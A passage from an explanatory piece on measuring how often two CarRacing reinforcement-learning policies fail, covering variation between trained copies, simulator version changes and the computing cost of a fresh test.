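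Suppose the failure rates of copies of one method typically differ from that method's average by a factor of three, so that the standard deviation of the log rate is ln 3, or 1.1. The log rates of two copies of the same method would then typically differ by about 1.55, which is a factor of 4.7. The observed ratio of 2.6 would therefore be unremarkable even if the two methods were equally good. Detecting a true ratio of 2.6 between the methods would take about 20 trained copies of each, even if the tester knew every copy's failure rate exactly. Nobody has measured how much the failure rates of CarRacing copies vary, so the number of copies needed could be much smaller or larger.

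### No re-evaluation so far

Nobody seems to have published a new estimate of the two failure rates since 2020. In 2024, Delecki and colleagues tested their newer sampler on four other systems. Work on CarRacing has continued to compare policies by average score. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) reports an average of 910.39 for a related attention method, with a p-value of about 10⁻²² for its improvement over the comparison method. The higher average doesn't show which method fails less often.

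A new test would have to use the original version of the simulator, or at least check that the version makes no difference. The Farama Foundation lists a later change that lets a car complete a lap after visiting 95% of the tiles, where the original required all of them. Under the old rule, a car that missed one tile kept losing 0.1 points a frame until it went back for the tile or ran out of time. The change could therefore shift the averages by more than the 4 points that separate the policies. It should hardly affect failures at 150, because those cars never get near the end of the lap.

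The test is now quite feasible. Sinha and colleagues used machines with 96 processor cores. At one rollout per core and one minute per rollout, 1.1 million naive rollouts would take one of these machines about eight days per policy. The 2025 attention study also reports doubling the speed of the original simulator. Both policies could drive the same tracks, since there is no traffic to react to them, but pairing them would save few rollouts if they do fail on different kinds of track. With a few more weeks of computing time, a tester could include several retrained copies of each policy and get a first measurement of how much failure rates vary between copies.
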